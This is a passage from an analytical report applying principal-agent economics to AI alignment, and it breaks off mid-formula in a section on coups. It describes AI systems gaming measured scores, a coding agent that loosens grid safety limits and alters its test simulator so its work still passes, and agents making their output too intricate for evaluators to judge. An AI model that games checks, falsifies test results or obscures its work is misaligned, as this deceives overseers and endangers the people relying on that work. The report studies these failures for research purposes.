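Economists could model a principal who overlooks a catastrophic action. Carlier and Davidson asked Daniel Garrett about a case like Russell's, in which an AI system controls the climate. Garrett said such a model is easy to write. The principal rewards the agent for reducing carbon dioxide and believes capturing carbon is the only way to reduce it. If some chemical reaction would also reduce carbon dioxide but indirectly kill everyone, "she could end up providing incentives to kill everyone." He thought economists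 may have paid little attention to this kind of unawareness because the conclusion follows so immediately. He also warned against reading the research as proof that such outcomes can't happen.

Carlier and Davidson found a published model with the same weakness. In it, an employer doesn't realise that a worker can improve short-run performance at the expense of her future profits. The worker does better if he knows he can do this, and the employer does worse, but both results are easy to predict from the model's assumptions. The weakness is more serious for AI, because people mainly disagree about whether the principal will overlook a catastrophic action and what that action could be, and the modeller has to assume answers to both questions before starting.

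Hanson disagreed in the comments, saying that many useful models, including supply and demand, have conclusions that follow quite directly from their assumptions, and that a model should be judged by whether it is useful.

An example with invented numbers partly supports both sides. Carlier and Davidson suggest that a realistic principal would suspect that the agent might do something terrible, but wouldn't know what. Suppose there is a chance *q* that the agent has an easy way to succeed that is as reliable as honest work but does damage *D* outside the project. The agent will use it only if the principal pays for success. Paying for success is now worth 60 − *qD* to her on average, and paying nothing is still worth 40, so she should offer the bonus only if *qD* is less than 20. If the damage would be 20,000, the bonus is a mistake if *q* exceeds one in a thousand.

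The result follows directly from the assumptions, as Garrett said it would. It is also useful, as Hanson said it could be, because it shows that a strong incentive can be a bad idea even when disaster is very unlikely. It doesn't help anyone estimate *q* or *D*, though. Economists can observe how buyers respond to prices, but nobody has comparable data on catastrophes that no one has thought of.

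In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), Alejandro Francetich and Burkhard Schipper study a principal who has not thought of some types of agent she might be dealing with. The agent can tell her about them before she offers any contracts. The agent is glad to do so if the principal has overlooked only types with higher costs, but no agent does so if she has overlooked only more efficient types.

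Suppose the principal thinks every job costs the agent 10, so she pays 25 for success, but four jobs in five are easy and cost only 5. An agent with an easy job nets 15. If she knew how common easy jobs were, she would do better to cut the pay to 12.5, and the agent would net only 5, so it keeps quiet. If she instead thought every job was easy and paid 12.5, an agent with a hard job would want her to know that hard jobs exist, provided she would then raise the pay. So a principal who underestimates how efficient her AI system is can't count on the system to correct her.

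Francetich and Schipper's result does more than restate their model's assumptions, which weakens the claim that models of unawareness are uninformative. It doesn't help us estimate the size of a catastrophe, because the principal in their model is wrong about the agent's costs, not its capacity for harm. Hanson was right that such models are worth building, though, as Carlier and Davidson argued, we can't use them to estimate how likely a disaster is.

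### Assumptions and the burden of argument

Hanson also complained that Carlier and Davidson had misreported him. They wrote that he sees the economic research as strong evidence against very high rents, but he replied that he had only said who bears the burden of argument.

That is an accurate account of the sentence he quoted. But in the same post, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, he wrote that Christiano's fear "doesn't fit" the research on agency failures, and in the comments he claimed that models with a limited principal don't show huge added rents. Both are claims about evidence, and only models of the right kind could support them.

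He objected more broadly to the complaint that the models are brittle. He wrote that thousands of critics have said economic theory can't be trusted because its assumptions are unproven and often wrong and its conclusions are sensitive to them, but that one can say the same about any theory in any field. Another commenter answered that the complaint is not equally serious for every field, since physicists can send a probe to a planet millions of miles away. Carlier and Davidson replied that they expected new agency models to be informative about the rents of AI agents. They denied only that one can infer much from existing models, which economists built for other situations.

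The narrower reply seems right to me, but only because the models leave out the case in dispute, a principal who reasons much worse than her agent. Every model leaves things out, and that alone is no reason to ignore it. This particular omission also weakens Hanson's appeal to the burden of argument, though he can still say that the pessimists have no body of economic research supporting them either.

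Hanson also advised Carlier and Davidson that people thinking about a strange future should look for similarly strange situations in the past. They welcomed the advice and proposed military security as an example, since guards have sometimes assassinated the leaders they were protecting.

### Wei Dai's question about rents

Wei Dai questioned Carlier and Davidson's original claim about rents, citing a model from a lecture in which the agent earns no rent even though interests diverge and monitoring is imperfect. The principal in that model makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, so she can offer the least the agent would accept. Wei Dai suggested that if rents appear only when agents face too little competition, they are more like monopoly profits and may not apply to AI systems.

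Carlier and Davidson explained that their views had changed while they were writing and they had not updated the sentence. They weakened "will" to "could", and replaced the claim that agents "inevitably" extract rents with the claim that economics is consistent with agents extracting them. They still found it very plausible that AI agents would earn rents, because only something close to perfect competition would eliminate rents entirely.

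Wei Dai still wanted to see a model in which imperfect monitoring alone gives the agent a rent. The reply was that a principal who could monitor perfectly would write a penalty for shirking into the contract. This explains why perfect monitoring removes rents, but it doesn't show that imperfect monitoring creates them. In the worked example, a deposit removed the rent without any improvement in monitoring.

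Wei Dai was therefore right that imperfect monitoring is not enough by itself, but the other condition need not be a shortage of competitors. In the example, it was that the agent had nothing to forfeit. For AI systems, much depends on whether they have anything of their own to lose.

### Work since 2020

Later research has filled part of the gap. In *Effects of limited and heterogeneous memory in hidden-action situations*, Reinwald, Leitner and Wall (2021) simulated a standard model in which the agent chooses how hard to work and shares the result with the principal. They changed the model by giving both parties limited memory. Limiting the principal's memory reduced the agent's payoff, while limiting the agent's memory affected neither party. The agent bore the whole loss, which is closer to what Hanson would predict than to what Bostrom fears. But being forgetful is different from being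 outwitted, and the agent in this model can only vary its effort, so it can't fake results or find a harmful shortcut.

Related work limits the principal in other ways. *Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* (2021) restricts the information available to each party, and *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (2022) makes attention costly for the principal.

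Economists have also done other work on unawareness. *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024) summarises several models, including some in which the principal is more aware than the agent. In two models of optimal delegation, the agent is more aware. Auster and Pavoni's agent reveals only extreme actions to the principal, while Lei and Zhao's tells her about only some of the circumstances she has overlooked. *Iterated Revelation* (2023) examines how to give experts a reason to reveal new actions. None of this work measures how losses grow as an agent's advantage over its principal increases.

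Recent writing on AI has mostly extended the framework without adding such a measure. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* argues more confidently than Carlier and Davidson that the economics applies to AI. It describes the damage from scheming as agency loss, the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does. This definition leaves open whether the gap widens as systems become more capable.

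LaCroix argues that misalignment can come from badly specified objectives, gaps in information, or conflicts between principals, and that fixing one of these doesn't guarantee progress on the others. He does address growth, through a "scaling hypothesis" that alignment gets harder as AI systems become more general, are used in more settings, and affect a wider variety of people. His example of the opposite case is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. He attributes part of its success to a narrow, well-defined target that directly concerns few people. If he is right, the difficulty of aligning a system depends more on its breadth than on its skill, and a system can far surpass humans at one task without being especially hard to align.

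LaCroix says that the hypothesis is not a formal theorem. His paper contains no model of a principal who is weaker than her agent and no estimate of how fast losses grow, so it doesn't fill the gap that Carlier and Davidson found. He also argues that nobody can measure misalignment for sufficiently complex objectives, because anyone who could measure the gap between a proxy and the real goal would use the measurement to build a better proxy. If so, his hypothesis would be untestable for the general systems it mainly concerns. But the argument seems too strong, since some measurements are informative even if they arrive too late to train on. A city may learn only after ten years that a policing system failed to reduce crime, but it will then know that the proxy was bad.

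## What formal models say when the agent becomes more capable

Economists have seldom modelled a principal who reasons worse than her agent, but simpler models can show what happens when some of the agent's abilities grow and others don't. Suppose honest work on the project worth 100 succeeds with probability 0.9 instead of 0.8. The principal then has to pay only 20 for success instead of 25, because success is better evidence that the agent worked. The agent's rent falls from 10 to 8, and the principal's share rises from 60 to 72.

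This agent has improved only at honest work. If it also got better at faking results, it might become more or less valuable to its principal.

### Getting better at the work and at gaming

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an agent with several tasks. Its main result, according to Wang and Huang's *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), is that agents shift effort from hard-to-measure tasks to easy-to-measure ones. The illustration below is this report's own simplification, in which one of the tasks is gaming.

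The agent chooses an amount of useful effort, *e*, and an amount of gaming, *g*. The principal values only *e*, but she can measure only the sum of the two. She pays the agent a share *b* of *e* + *g*, plus a fixed fee. The agent's cost is

*e*²/2*a* + *g*²/2*k*

where *a* is its ability at useful work and *k* its ability at gaming. Greater ability makes the same amount of effort cheaper, and each extra unit costs more than the one before.

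The agent's marginal benefit from useful effort is *b* and its marginal cost is *e*/*a*, so it chooses *e* = *ab*. By the same reasoning, it chooses a level of gaming *g* = *kb*. A stronger incentive therefore increases both useful effort and gaming.

The principal sets the fixed fee so that the agent is just willing to accept. The fee can be negative, meaning the agent pays for the job in advance. She therefore bears the agent's whole cost, including the cost of gaming, and keeps *ab* − (*a* + *k*)*b*²/2. Her best share is *b* = *a*/(*a* + *k*), which gives her *a*²/(2(*a* + *k*)).

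| Ability at useful work, *a* | Ability at gaming, *k* | What the principal believes | Share *b* | Useful effort | Gaming | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The truth | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | The truth | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | The truth | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 4 | That *k* is still 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

When both abilities rise from 1 to 4, the principal's payoff also quadruples. A perfectly faithful agent would have given her *a*/2, so she loses half of the possible value both before and after the change. This is the proportional scaling that Hanson takes as his default. In general she loses a fraction *k*/(*a* + *k*) of the possible value, so his default holds here whenever the two abilities grow at the same rate, and she loses a smaller fraction if useful ability grows faster.

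If only the agent's gaming ability rises and the principal knows it, she weakens the incentive and her payoff drops to 0.1. This resembles the first part of Christiano's scenario, but she still gains something by delegating, however large *k* becomes.

If she instead keeps the terms she set when *k* was 1, the agent games four times as much and she pays for all of it. Her payoff is −0.5, which is 0.75 lower than she expected and worse than if she had never hired the agent. Shah thought this could happen to a principal who misjudges her agent. Half of the difference goes to the agent as rent, and the other half covers the extra effort it wasted on gaming. If *k* keeps growing and she never changes the terms, her payoff is 0.5 − 0.25*k*, which has no lower limit.

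The agent is identical in the last two rows of the table, so its ability alone doesn't determine which of these writers is right. Carlier and Davidson warned that results in this field depend heavily on assumptions, and here the deciding assumption is what the principal knows. A principal who underestimates an agent's ability can also lose out even if the ratio of its gaming to its useful work stays the same. If both abilities rose to 4 and she kept the old terms, she would still get 0.25 and the agent would take a rent of 0.75. Christiano's worry about wealth passing to AI systems fits that case well.

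An employer would probably notice the mistake, because she would get a bill for 1.25 instead of the 0.5 she expected. A developer may not notice, because she pays nothing extra when a system in training earns a high reward, and she may be pleased by an inflated score that should alarm her.

### What the principal overlooks

The principal in the last row of the table knew that gaming was possible. If it had never occurred to her, she would have treated *k* as zero and offered the best contract for an agent that can't game, in which the agent pays her 0.5 in advance and keeps the full measured amount, a share of 1. With *k* at 4, that contract leaves her at −3.5. The less gaming she expects, the stronger the incentive she offers, and the more she loses if she is wrong.

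Economists were formally modeling surprises between principals and agents well before the current debate about AI. In Zhao's *Moral Hazard With Unawareness* (2008), the principal or the agent may be unaware of actions that either could take. The principal designs the contract around what she believes the agent is aware of, though she may be wrong, and she can use the contract to tell the agent about actions it has overlooked. After they sign, either party may be surprised by what the other does.

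Zhao also finds that becoming aware of more is not always valuable. The project worth 100 suggests one way this can happen. An agent that discovers how to fake success loses its rent of 10 if the principal learns of the discovery and stops paying for success.

In most of this research, the principal is aware of more than the agent. Chen and Zhao (2013), in *Solution Concepts of Principal-Agent Models with Unawareness of Actions*, assume that she knows every available action while the agent may not, and von Thadden and Zhao (2014) extend the multitask model to agents who differ in their unawareness. People who worry about AI have the opposite case in mind, where the agent is aware of more than the principal. But a principal could also use a defence that Chen and Zhao describe for the agent. A sophisticated agent considers whether the principal would have offered the same terms if she had nothing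 to hide, and refuses an offer that looks too good to be true, whereas a naive agent accepts the contract as written.

Someone who receives a plan from an AI system could ask why a faithful system would have recommended it. If the plan makes little sense unless the system is also taking some hidden action, she can reject it without knowing what that action is. This test gets harder to apply as the capability gap widens, because a good plan from a much more capable system may also make little sense to her. She would then have to reject many good plans to avoid a bad one.

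Odd terms can be honest mistakes as well as traps. Chen and Zhao find that a weaker party that allows for this is easier to exploit when traps are rare. If the same holds for people who supervise AI systems, an AI's long record of good behaviour would make its supervisors easier to fool, as Bostrom feared.

### Objectives that leave something out

A principal's measure can leave out something she wants, as well as count something she doesn't, as in the multitask illustration. In Wang and Huang's model, the quality of an AI system's work has many aspects, and the system's score covers only some of them. The system divides limited effort among all the aspects, responding partly to the score and partly to what the principal values.

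They prove that if the score has any influence and misses at least one aspect, the system never puts more effort into the missed aspects than a faithful system would, and it delivers less value overall. They apply this to sycophancy in language models. If the people who rate a model's answers can't tell a wrong but pleasing answer from a correct but unwelcome one, their ratings overvalue pleasing answers, and the model puts too much effort into pleasing them.

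This proves that there is a loss, but not that it grows with capability. Wang and Huang represent capability as the size of the effort budget. If the score stays the same and the budget grows, the system puts at least as much effort into every aspect as before, including those the score doesn't measure. A more capable system is therefore always better for the principal in this part of their analysis, as Hanson would expect.

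Wang and Huang argue that gaming gets worse as developers give a system more tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. Each tool and each pair of tools can be used well or badly. If each counts as one aspect of quality, 10 tools produce 55 aspects and 100 tools produce 5,050. A developer who checks five aspects per tool covers 50 of the 55, but only 500 of the 5,050. Wang and Huang prove that the share of aspects checked shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools.

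They conclude that gaming becomes more severe without limit, but their proof has a gap. They assume that the distortion always increases as coverage falls, and the earlier result they cite doesn't establish this.

A simple case that meets their assumptions shows that the claim can be false. In this case, every aspect is equally valuable, quality rises with the square root of effort, and the system gives equal weight to the score and to the principal's aims. If the score weights each aspect it covers exactly as the principal does, she loses 5.7 percent of the possible value when the score covers a third of the aspects, but only 0.5 percent when it covers one in a hundred, because a score that covers so little has little effect on what the system does.

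If the score's total weight always equals the total weight of all the principal's aims, however few aspects the score covers, the loss rises from 18 percent to 80 percent over the same range. More tools therefore make gaming worse if developers keep training just as hard on a score that covers less and less of the work. That may well describe current practice. To help find out, Wang and Huang propose giving the same model more tools and measuring its work on aspects that no score covers.

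*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a system that can use up the things its objective leaves out, whereas a system in the previous model can only neglect them. People in this new model value several attributes of the world, all of which compete for limited resources. A designer gives the system an objective that mentions only some of these attributes, and the system keeps improving those for as long as it can.

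The example is a website that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the total value is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement.

In an invented example, revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The system raises the first two by lowering the other two. This helps at first, and the total reaches 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and diversity and well-being fall to zero, which brings the total down to 14.1. The designer would have been better off with a weaker system that got stuck halfway.

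The loss in this example is limited because no attribute can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. At least one attribute that the objective omits must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Pursuing any fixed objective that leaves something out will then eventually reduce people's welfare below any given level, whichever method the system uses.

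Equal growth in every ability did no harm in the multitask illustration, because the agent's gaming wasted only effort. Here the system makes further progress by sacrificing things the designer values. The theorem describes what happens if optimisation continues for long enough, and doesn't include a measure of intelligence. Capability matters because a more capable system would presumably optimise further, or reach the same point sooner.

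Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid this result. If the system leaves every attribute that the objective omits unchanged, any improvement on the objective is a real improvement. They acknowledge that it is hard to make a system avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. Their condition is a precise version of the general penalty on side effects that LeCun's proposal seemed to need.

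The designer can instead revise the objective at regular intervals. In the website example, she would first name revenue and engagement, because they are the scarcest attributes and so give the most value for the resources they use. When all four attributes reached 5, she would stop the system or change its objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this guarantees improvement if the reviews are frequent enough relative to how fast the system changes the world, and if the system does not waste resources. If the system might destroy something valuable for a negligible gain, the best guarantee the designer can have is to switch it off immediately.

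The proof also requires the principal to see the current state of the world, know what she values in it, and be able to change the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave limits on human rationality to future work. A more capable agent could break these conditions by acting faster than people can review its work, making the world too complicated for them to judge, or preventing them from intervening. If it did none of these things, the theorem would give little reason to fear it.

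### How much a designer would have to specify

A designer who can't revise the objective has to get it right in advance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates the least information she would have to supply for objectives that depend on the outcomes a system brings about, such as a cure for cancer, and not on whether its actions resemble what a person would do.

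In one formal model, an outcome is catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold somewhere between what two robots would bring about. An untrained robot that moves at random falls over, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that pursues an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world so that people could not live in it. Neither robot is guided by what people want, so the danger comes from the second robot's competence.

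One example from Marklund and colleagues is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is based on the number of outages and on simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces the number of outages, and alters the simulator so that its software still passes the tests. The grid is then at serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but they argue that there are too many such failures to list.

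The main theorem is that a safe objective must contain at least *D*/*p* bits of information about what the designer wants. Here *p* is the greatest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and *D* is how far the safety threshold lies above the value of pursuing an arbitrary goal. When *p* is small, the designer needs many fallback plans, because any single safe outcome will probably be unreachable.

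As an invented example, suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the threshold is 0.5, and an arbitrary goal achieves one millionth. *D* is then about 9 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the designer must supply at least 9 billion bits, or about 1.1 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues reach a far larger figure. They suggest that specifying one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

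But only the information needed to pick out some safe outcome counts in the theorem. That can be much less than it takes to describe a safe outcome fully, because many details of how a grid's software behaves don't affect safety.

The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. But someone who knows that a blackout in one city is bad can infer that a blackout in the next city would be bad too. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the result to groups of similar outcomes, with *p* now the chance of reaching a whole group. They argue that *p* may stay tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together.

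This step is doubtful. An operator can nearly always keep a grid running much as it runs today. If all such outcomes count as one group, *p* is close to 1 and the minimum falls to a few bits. The theorem is much more worrying for tasks with no familiar, acceptable result within easy reach, and these are often the tasks for which people would most want a superintelligent system.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a limited agent can be useful even with a poor objective, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer supplies, some objective containing no more than that amount will improve on uninformed behaviour if she limits how hard the agent pursues it. They assume that some uninformed strategies turn out better than others. The proof doesn't show where to set the limit, and the improvement may be very small. Developers already limit their systems in roughly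 this way when they stop training early or keep a system close to an earlier version of itself, but they also give up some of the value a more capable system could produce.

Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces, but the results don't necessarily apply to every system. Developers usually stop training a system before they release it, and a system that no longer learns may not be maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems are safe. They also expect a designer to do better if she can keep updating the objective while watching the system work, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved for their own model.

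### Agents that weaken their own evaluation

People can update an objective sensibly only if they can still judge the agent's work. Wang and Huang suggest that a sufficiently capable agent would put some of its effort into making its work harder to judge. It could do this without tampering with the evaluator, by producing outputs too long and intricate for the evaluator to follow.

In this model, an agent with a small effort budget gains more by working than by confusing its evaluator. As its budget grows, extra work brings diminishing returns, while weakening the evaluation brings larger gains because the agent has more effort to redirect towards whatever the evaluation still counts. Beyond some threshold, the agent does better by weakening the evaluation. If the change is sharp enough, there could be a "capability trap", a range in which a more capable agent leaves the principal worse off.

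Wang and Huang present both the threshold and the trap as conjectures. To prove the threshold exists, they would have to show that the net benefit of weakening the evaluation rises steadily with capability, which depends on details they have not specified. They also assume that evaluation never becomes more effective as agents become more capable. This assumption could fail if people use capable AI systems as evaluators.

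The multitask illustration shows that a trap of this kind is possible. If the agent's useful ability rises from 1 to 2 while its gaming ability rises from 1 to 10, the principal's payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.17, even though she knows both abilities and chooses the best contract. She would prefer the earlier agent, although the new one is better at everything. She is still better off than if she had not delegated, and the illustration gives no reason to expect gaming ability to grow so much faster than useful ability.

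Wang and Huang call their conjecture the first economic formalisation of Bostrom's treacherous turn. Like Bostrom's agent, theirs changes its behaviour because its opportunities change, while its goals stay the same. But it has no plan to escape control, and the worst it does is make its work harder to check.

### Choosing what to delegate

A principal often can't make an agent more faithful, but she can choose which decisions to give it. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) asks when she should delegate to an agent that is better informed than she is but doesn't quite share her values. It considers the agent's accuracy, its alignment with her, and its reach, meaning the range of options and situations open to the agent.

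In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it is better, and brings her 2 on average. She could instead let Bob decide for her, after he learns one of the two values that the box doesn't contain. If he shared her values, he would bring her 2.33 on average. But Bob is equally likely to overvalue the contents by 4 or undervalue them by 3, and neither of them knows in advance which error he will make. He therefore opens some boxes that he should leave shut and leaves shut some that he should open. Alice gets only 1.92 on average if she delegates, so she should decide for herself.

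Misalignment harms Alice only when it changes a decision, and a smaller difference in values would not have changed any. If Bob were off by only half a unit in either direction, he would make the same choices as a faithful agent, and Alice should delegate.

This explains why Herrmann and colleagues reach such different conclusions about narrow and general delegation. They prove that a principal should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if learning the agent's beliefs and values would lead her to share its preferences between any two options. If they would still disagree about some pair of options, the agent could face a choice between those two and would choose against her. The proof requires a very rich set of possible decisions. Over a limited set, the disagreement may never come up, or the benefit of the agent's better information may outweigh the harm from the disagreement.

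So a principal can reasonably use a misaligned agent for one kind of work and still refuse to put it in charge of everything. This supports both Hanson's view of ordinary jobs and Bostrom's view that a superintelligence with general authority would need to share our values very closely.

Delegation can become more attractive when the agent has more options, even if the agent is no better informed. Herrmann and colleagues give Alice access to three boxes and Bob access to the same three plus two better ones. Each is presented with one of their boxes at random, and both follow the same rule for opening it. Alice would get 0.67 on average by herself and 1.9 through Bob, so she should hire him even if he charges a fee of 1.

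Herrmann and colleagues note that an agent's reach can also make the principal much worse off. Suppose Bob could open a sixth box that is worth −20 to Alice but benefits him. If he is as likely to face this box as any other, her average payoff from relying on him falls to −1.75. The extra options that made Bob worth hiring now make him dangerous, even though he is no smarter than Alice.

Alice can make this comparison only if she knows about the sixth box, or at least gives some probability to boxes like it. Herrmann and colleagues allow her to be uncertain about Bob's beliefs, his values and the situations he will meet, but they assume she reasons perfectly about these possibilities. They also simulate a principal who learns from experience whether to delegate, and find that she tends to settle on the better choice. They note that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise.

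## What happens when human agents know more or hold more power than their principals

Hanson told Christiano that human experience does not suggest that smarter people make worse agents. But experience with agents who know more than their principals differs from experience with agents who hold more power. An estate agent knows more about house prices than most sellers but can't take their houses. A general may be no cleverer than his king, but he commands more soldiers and could use them to seize the throne.

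### Estate agents who sell their own homes

Someone selling a house hires an agent who knows what it should fetch. The agent also advises whether to wait for a better offer, but receives only a small share of any increase in the price. Suppose the first offer is 300,000, waiting ten days would bring 311,100, and the agent's commission is 1.5 percent. Waiting would earn the seller nearly 11,000 more and the agent 166.50 more. An agent who would rather save the ten days than earn the extra 166.50 will advise the seller to accept the first offer.

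An estate agent selling their own home keeps the whole gain from waiting for a better offer. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, therefore compared homes owned by estate agents with other homes. The agents' own homes sold for 3.7 percent more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after controlling for recorded differences between the houses. Some of the price difference may have other causes, such as agents being more willing to wait or keeping their homes in better condition in ways the data don't record.

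If most of the gap comes from self-interested advice, the agent gains very little from it. In the example, the seller loses nearly 11,000 so that the agent can avoid ten days of work worth perhaps 200. The residual loss is large relative to the agent's rent, but only a few percent of the house's value. It stays this small partly because the seller sees the final price, can look up what similar houses sold for, and can refuse any offer.

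### Physicians as patients

A woman in labour usually can't get an independent second opinion, and she has little time to learn whether she needs the caesarean her doctor recommends. In the United States, doctors who charge for each service typically earn about $400 to $500 more for a caesarean than for a vaginal delivery, and the operation takes less of their time on average.

Johnson and Rehavi (2016), in *Physicians Treating Physicians*, compared mothers who were physicians with other mothers from educated families. They used records of first births in California from 1996 to 2005, which included 3,286 physician-mothers. In hospitals not run by a health insurer, physician-mothers were 2.14 percentage points less likely to have a caesarean than comparable mothers, whose rate was about 29 percent. This is a relative reduction of about 7 percent.

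Physician mothers and other mothers had scheduled caesareans equally often. The whole difference came from operations that doctors recommended after labour had begun, when the guidelines are vaguer and an uninformed patient depends most on her doctor. A dislike of surgery among physicians is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Choice of hospital doesn't fully explain it either, since the gap was still 1.68 points among mothers at the same hospital.

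In hospitals that belong to a health insurer, most doctors draw a salary, and groups of doctors that stay under budget can earn extra. Caesareans cost these hospitals more, so doctors there have an incentive to perform fewer rather than more. Johnson and Rehavi found that mothers who weren't physicians had fewer caesareans in these hospitals than in others, while physician-mothers had them at the same rate in both kinds of hospital once the comparison allowed for medical risk. Physician-mothers and their babies also had fewer health problems. The financial incentive seems to have influenced treatment only for patients who couldn't judge their doctors' advice.

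The loss also varied with how much the patient knew. Among physician-mothers, those whose specialties gave them the most relevant knowledge had the lowest caesarean rates. The gap in understanding causes a loss here, but a modest one, as in the earlier example of easy and hard jobs. Other estimates for medicine are higher. Johnson and Rehavi cite a Swiss survey in which physicians reported having major operations a third less often than other people, and an estimate that unnecessary treatment may account for nearly 10% of American health spending.

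Their model shows how informed patients can protect uninformed ones. A doctor who recommends an unnecessary operation earns extra profit from a patient who trusts the advice, but annoys a patient who knows better. If the doctor can't tell which kind of patient this is, the risk of annoyance restrains the advice. In the simplest version, the doctor recommends surgery to patients whose need falls short of the proper threshold by up to

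(1 − *p*)π/2*p*

where π is the extra profit and *p* is the chance that the patient is informed. The shortfall is measured in units that each cost the doctor one unit of an informed patient's goodwill. If half of all patients are informed, the doctor goes wrong by up to 0.5π. If one in ten is informed, the limit is 4.5π, and if one in a hundred is, it is 49.5π. So a fairly small informed minority can restrain a doctor a good deal, but the protection disappears as that minority shrinks to nothing.

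The evidence is mixed on whether lawsuits restrain doctors. Of the studies Johnson and Rehavi review, two found that the threat of malpractice suits slightly raised caesarean rates, one found no effect, and one found a sizeable fall.

The house sales and the births both compare clients who know more with clients who know less, so neither shows whether a client loses more with an abler agent. A direct test might compare what owners lose under company managers of different ability. It would have to measure the loss as a share of what each manager produces, since abler managers presumably tend to run larger companies, where the same percentage of waste comes to more money. It would also have to distinguish rent from ordinary pay for talent. Armies come closer to such a test, because a ruler can choose between a brilliant general and a mediocre one, knowing that either might turn on her.

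### Deposed children

Armstrong answered Hanson's example of an imaginary young monarch with historical cases. Edward V of England became king at twelve, and his uncle and protector, Richard III, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, reigned for 36 days before his main administrator removed him. In China, the Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor under house arrest, although he was by then an adult.

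A commenter objected that these examples suffer from an obvious selection bias, since a list of deposed child rulers leaves out those who kept their thrones. Armstrong had added that advisers also deposed many adult rulers, but the commenter thought this weakened his case. If advisers deposed adults as often as children, the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser made no difference, and the examples would be an argument against delegating to anyone. The commenter allowed that an adviser's absolute ability might still matter. Comparing child rulers with adult rulers can't show whether it does, since both had advisers of about the same quality.

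Armstrong replied that he had used the example of children mainly because Hanson did, and had brought up agents deposing their principals because economists seldom list this among agency problems. His examples support this narrower point, since they show human agents taking everything from a principal, sometimes even his life.

To learn whether a less able principal is in more danger, we would need to compare how often child and adult rulers were overthrown in otherwise similar kingdoms. Research on succession offers only indirect evidence. Under primogeniture the eldest son inherits, however young he is, while election and inheritance by brothers were more likely to produce adult kings ready for battle. Yet according to Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*, a blog post about a book on succession, primogeniture was associated with fewer coups and depositions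 in 27 European monarchies between 1000 and 1800. It was also associated with longer reigns and fewer civil wars when a ruler died.

Child kings may still have lost the throne more often than adult kings under the same succession rule, and the advantages of a predictable succession may have outweighed that danger. But if powerful subjects stayed loyal mainly because of the ruler's own ability, a succession rule that put children on the throne should have done badly.

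Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, attribute the pattern to the elite's expectations. If a ruler has no heir, the elite have little reason to stay loyal, because he can't reward them after he dies. If he appoints a successor, that person has both the means and a motive to remove him early. A young son has less reason to do so because he can wait to inherit.

Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) also found that monarchs with more relatives were less likely to lose their thrones to rivals among the elite. Female relatives lowered the risk of being deposed by either outsiders or family, while male relatives mainly lowered the risk from outsiders, which fits what happened to Edward V. In *Sons and Lovers*, Wang (2018) also looks more to marriage and inheritance than to formal political institutions to explain how long over 1,000 monarchs in China and Europe survived.

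A weak principal could therefore be fairly safe if enough powerful people gained from keeping her in place.

### The guardianship dilemma

More recent rulers have had most to fear from their own armies. McMahon and Slantchev (2015) report in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that coups caused more than two thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. Coups made up nearly 9 percent of all changes of leader between 1919 and 2004.

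An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove her. If she keeps it weak, a foreign enemy or a rebellion may defeat her. Costa Rica avoids the problem by having no army, but most states don't think they can safely do that. The usual view is that a ruler is in most danger of a coup when a serious enemy forces her to build up her army.

McMahon and Slantchev argue that this overlooks what happens after the coup. When soldiers overthrew the president of Mali in 2012, the state still had to fight the same Tuareg rebels. A general who wants to rule must defeat both the government and its enemy, so a dangerous enemy gives him a reason to stay loyal.

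In their model, the army's strength *s* is the general's ability multiplied by the resources the ruler gives him. The ruler's own guard has a strength of 1 and the enemy has a strength of *T*. An army of strength *s* beats an opponent of strength *x* with probability *s*/(*s* + *x*). The general receives a benefit *b* if he stays loyal and beats the enemy, 1 if he seizes power and beats the enemy, and nothing if he loses either fight. Attempting a coup costs him *c*. Loyalty is therefore worth

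*bs*/(*s* + *T*)

to him on average, and a coup is worth

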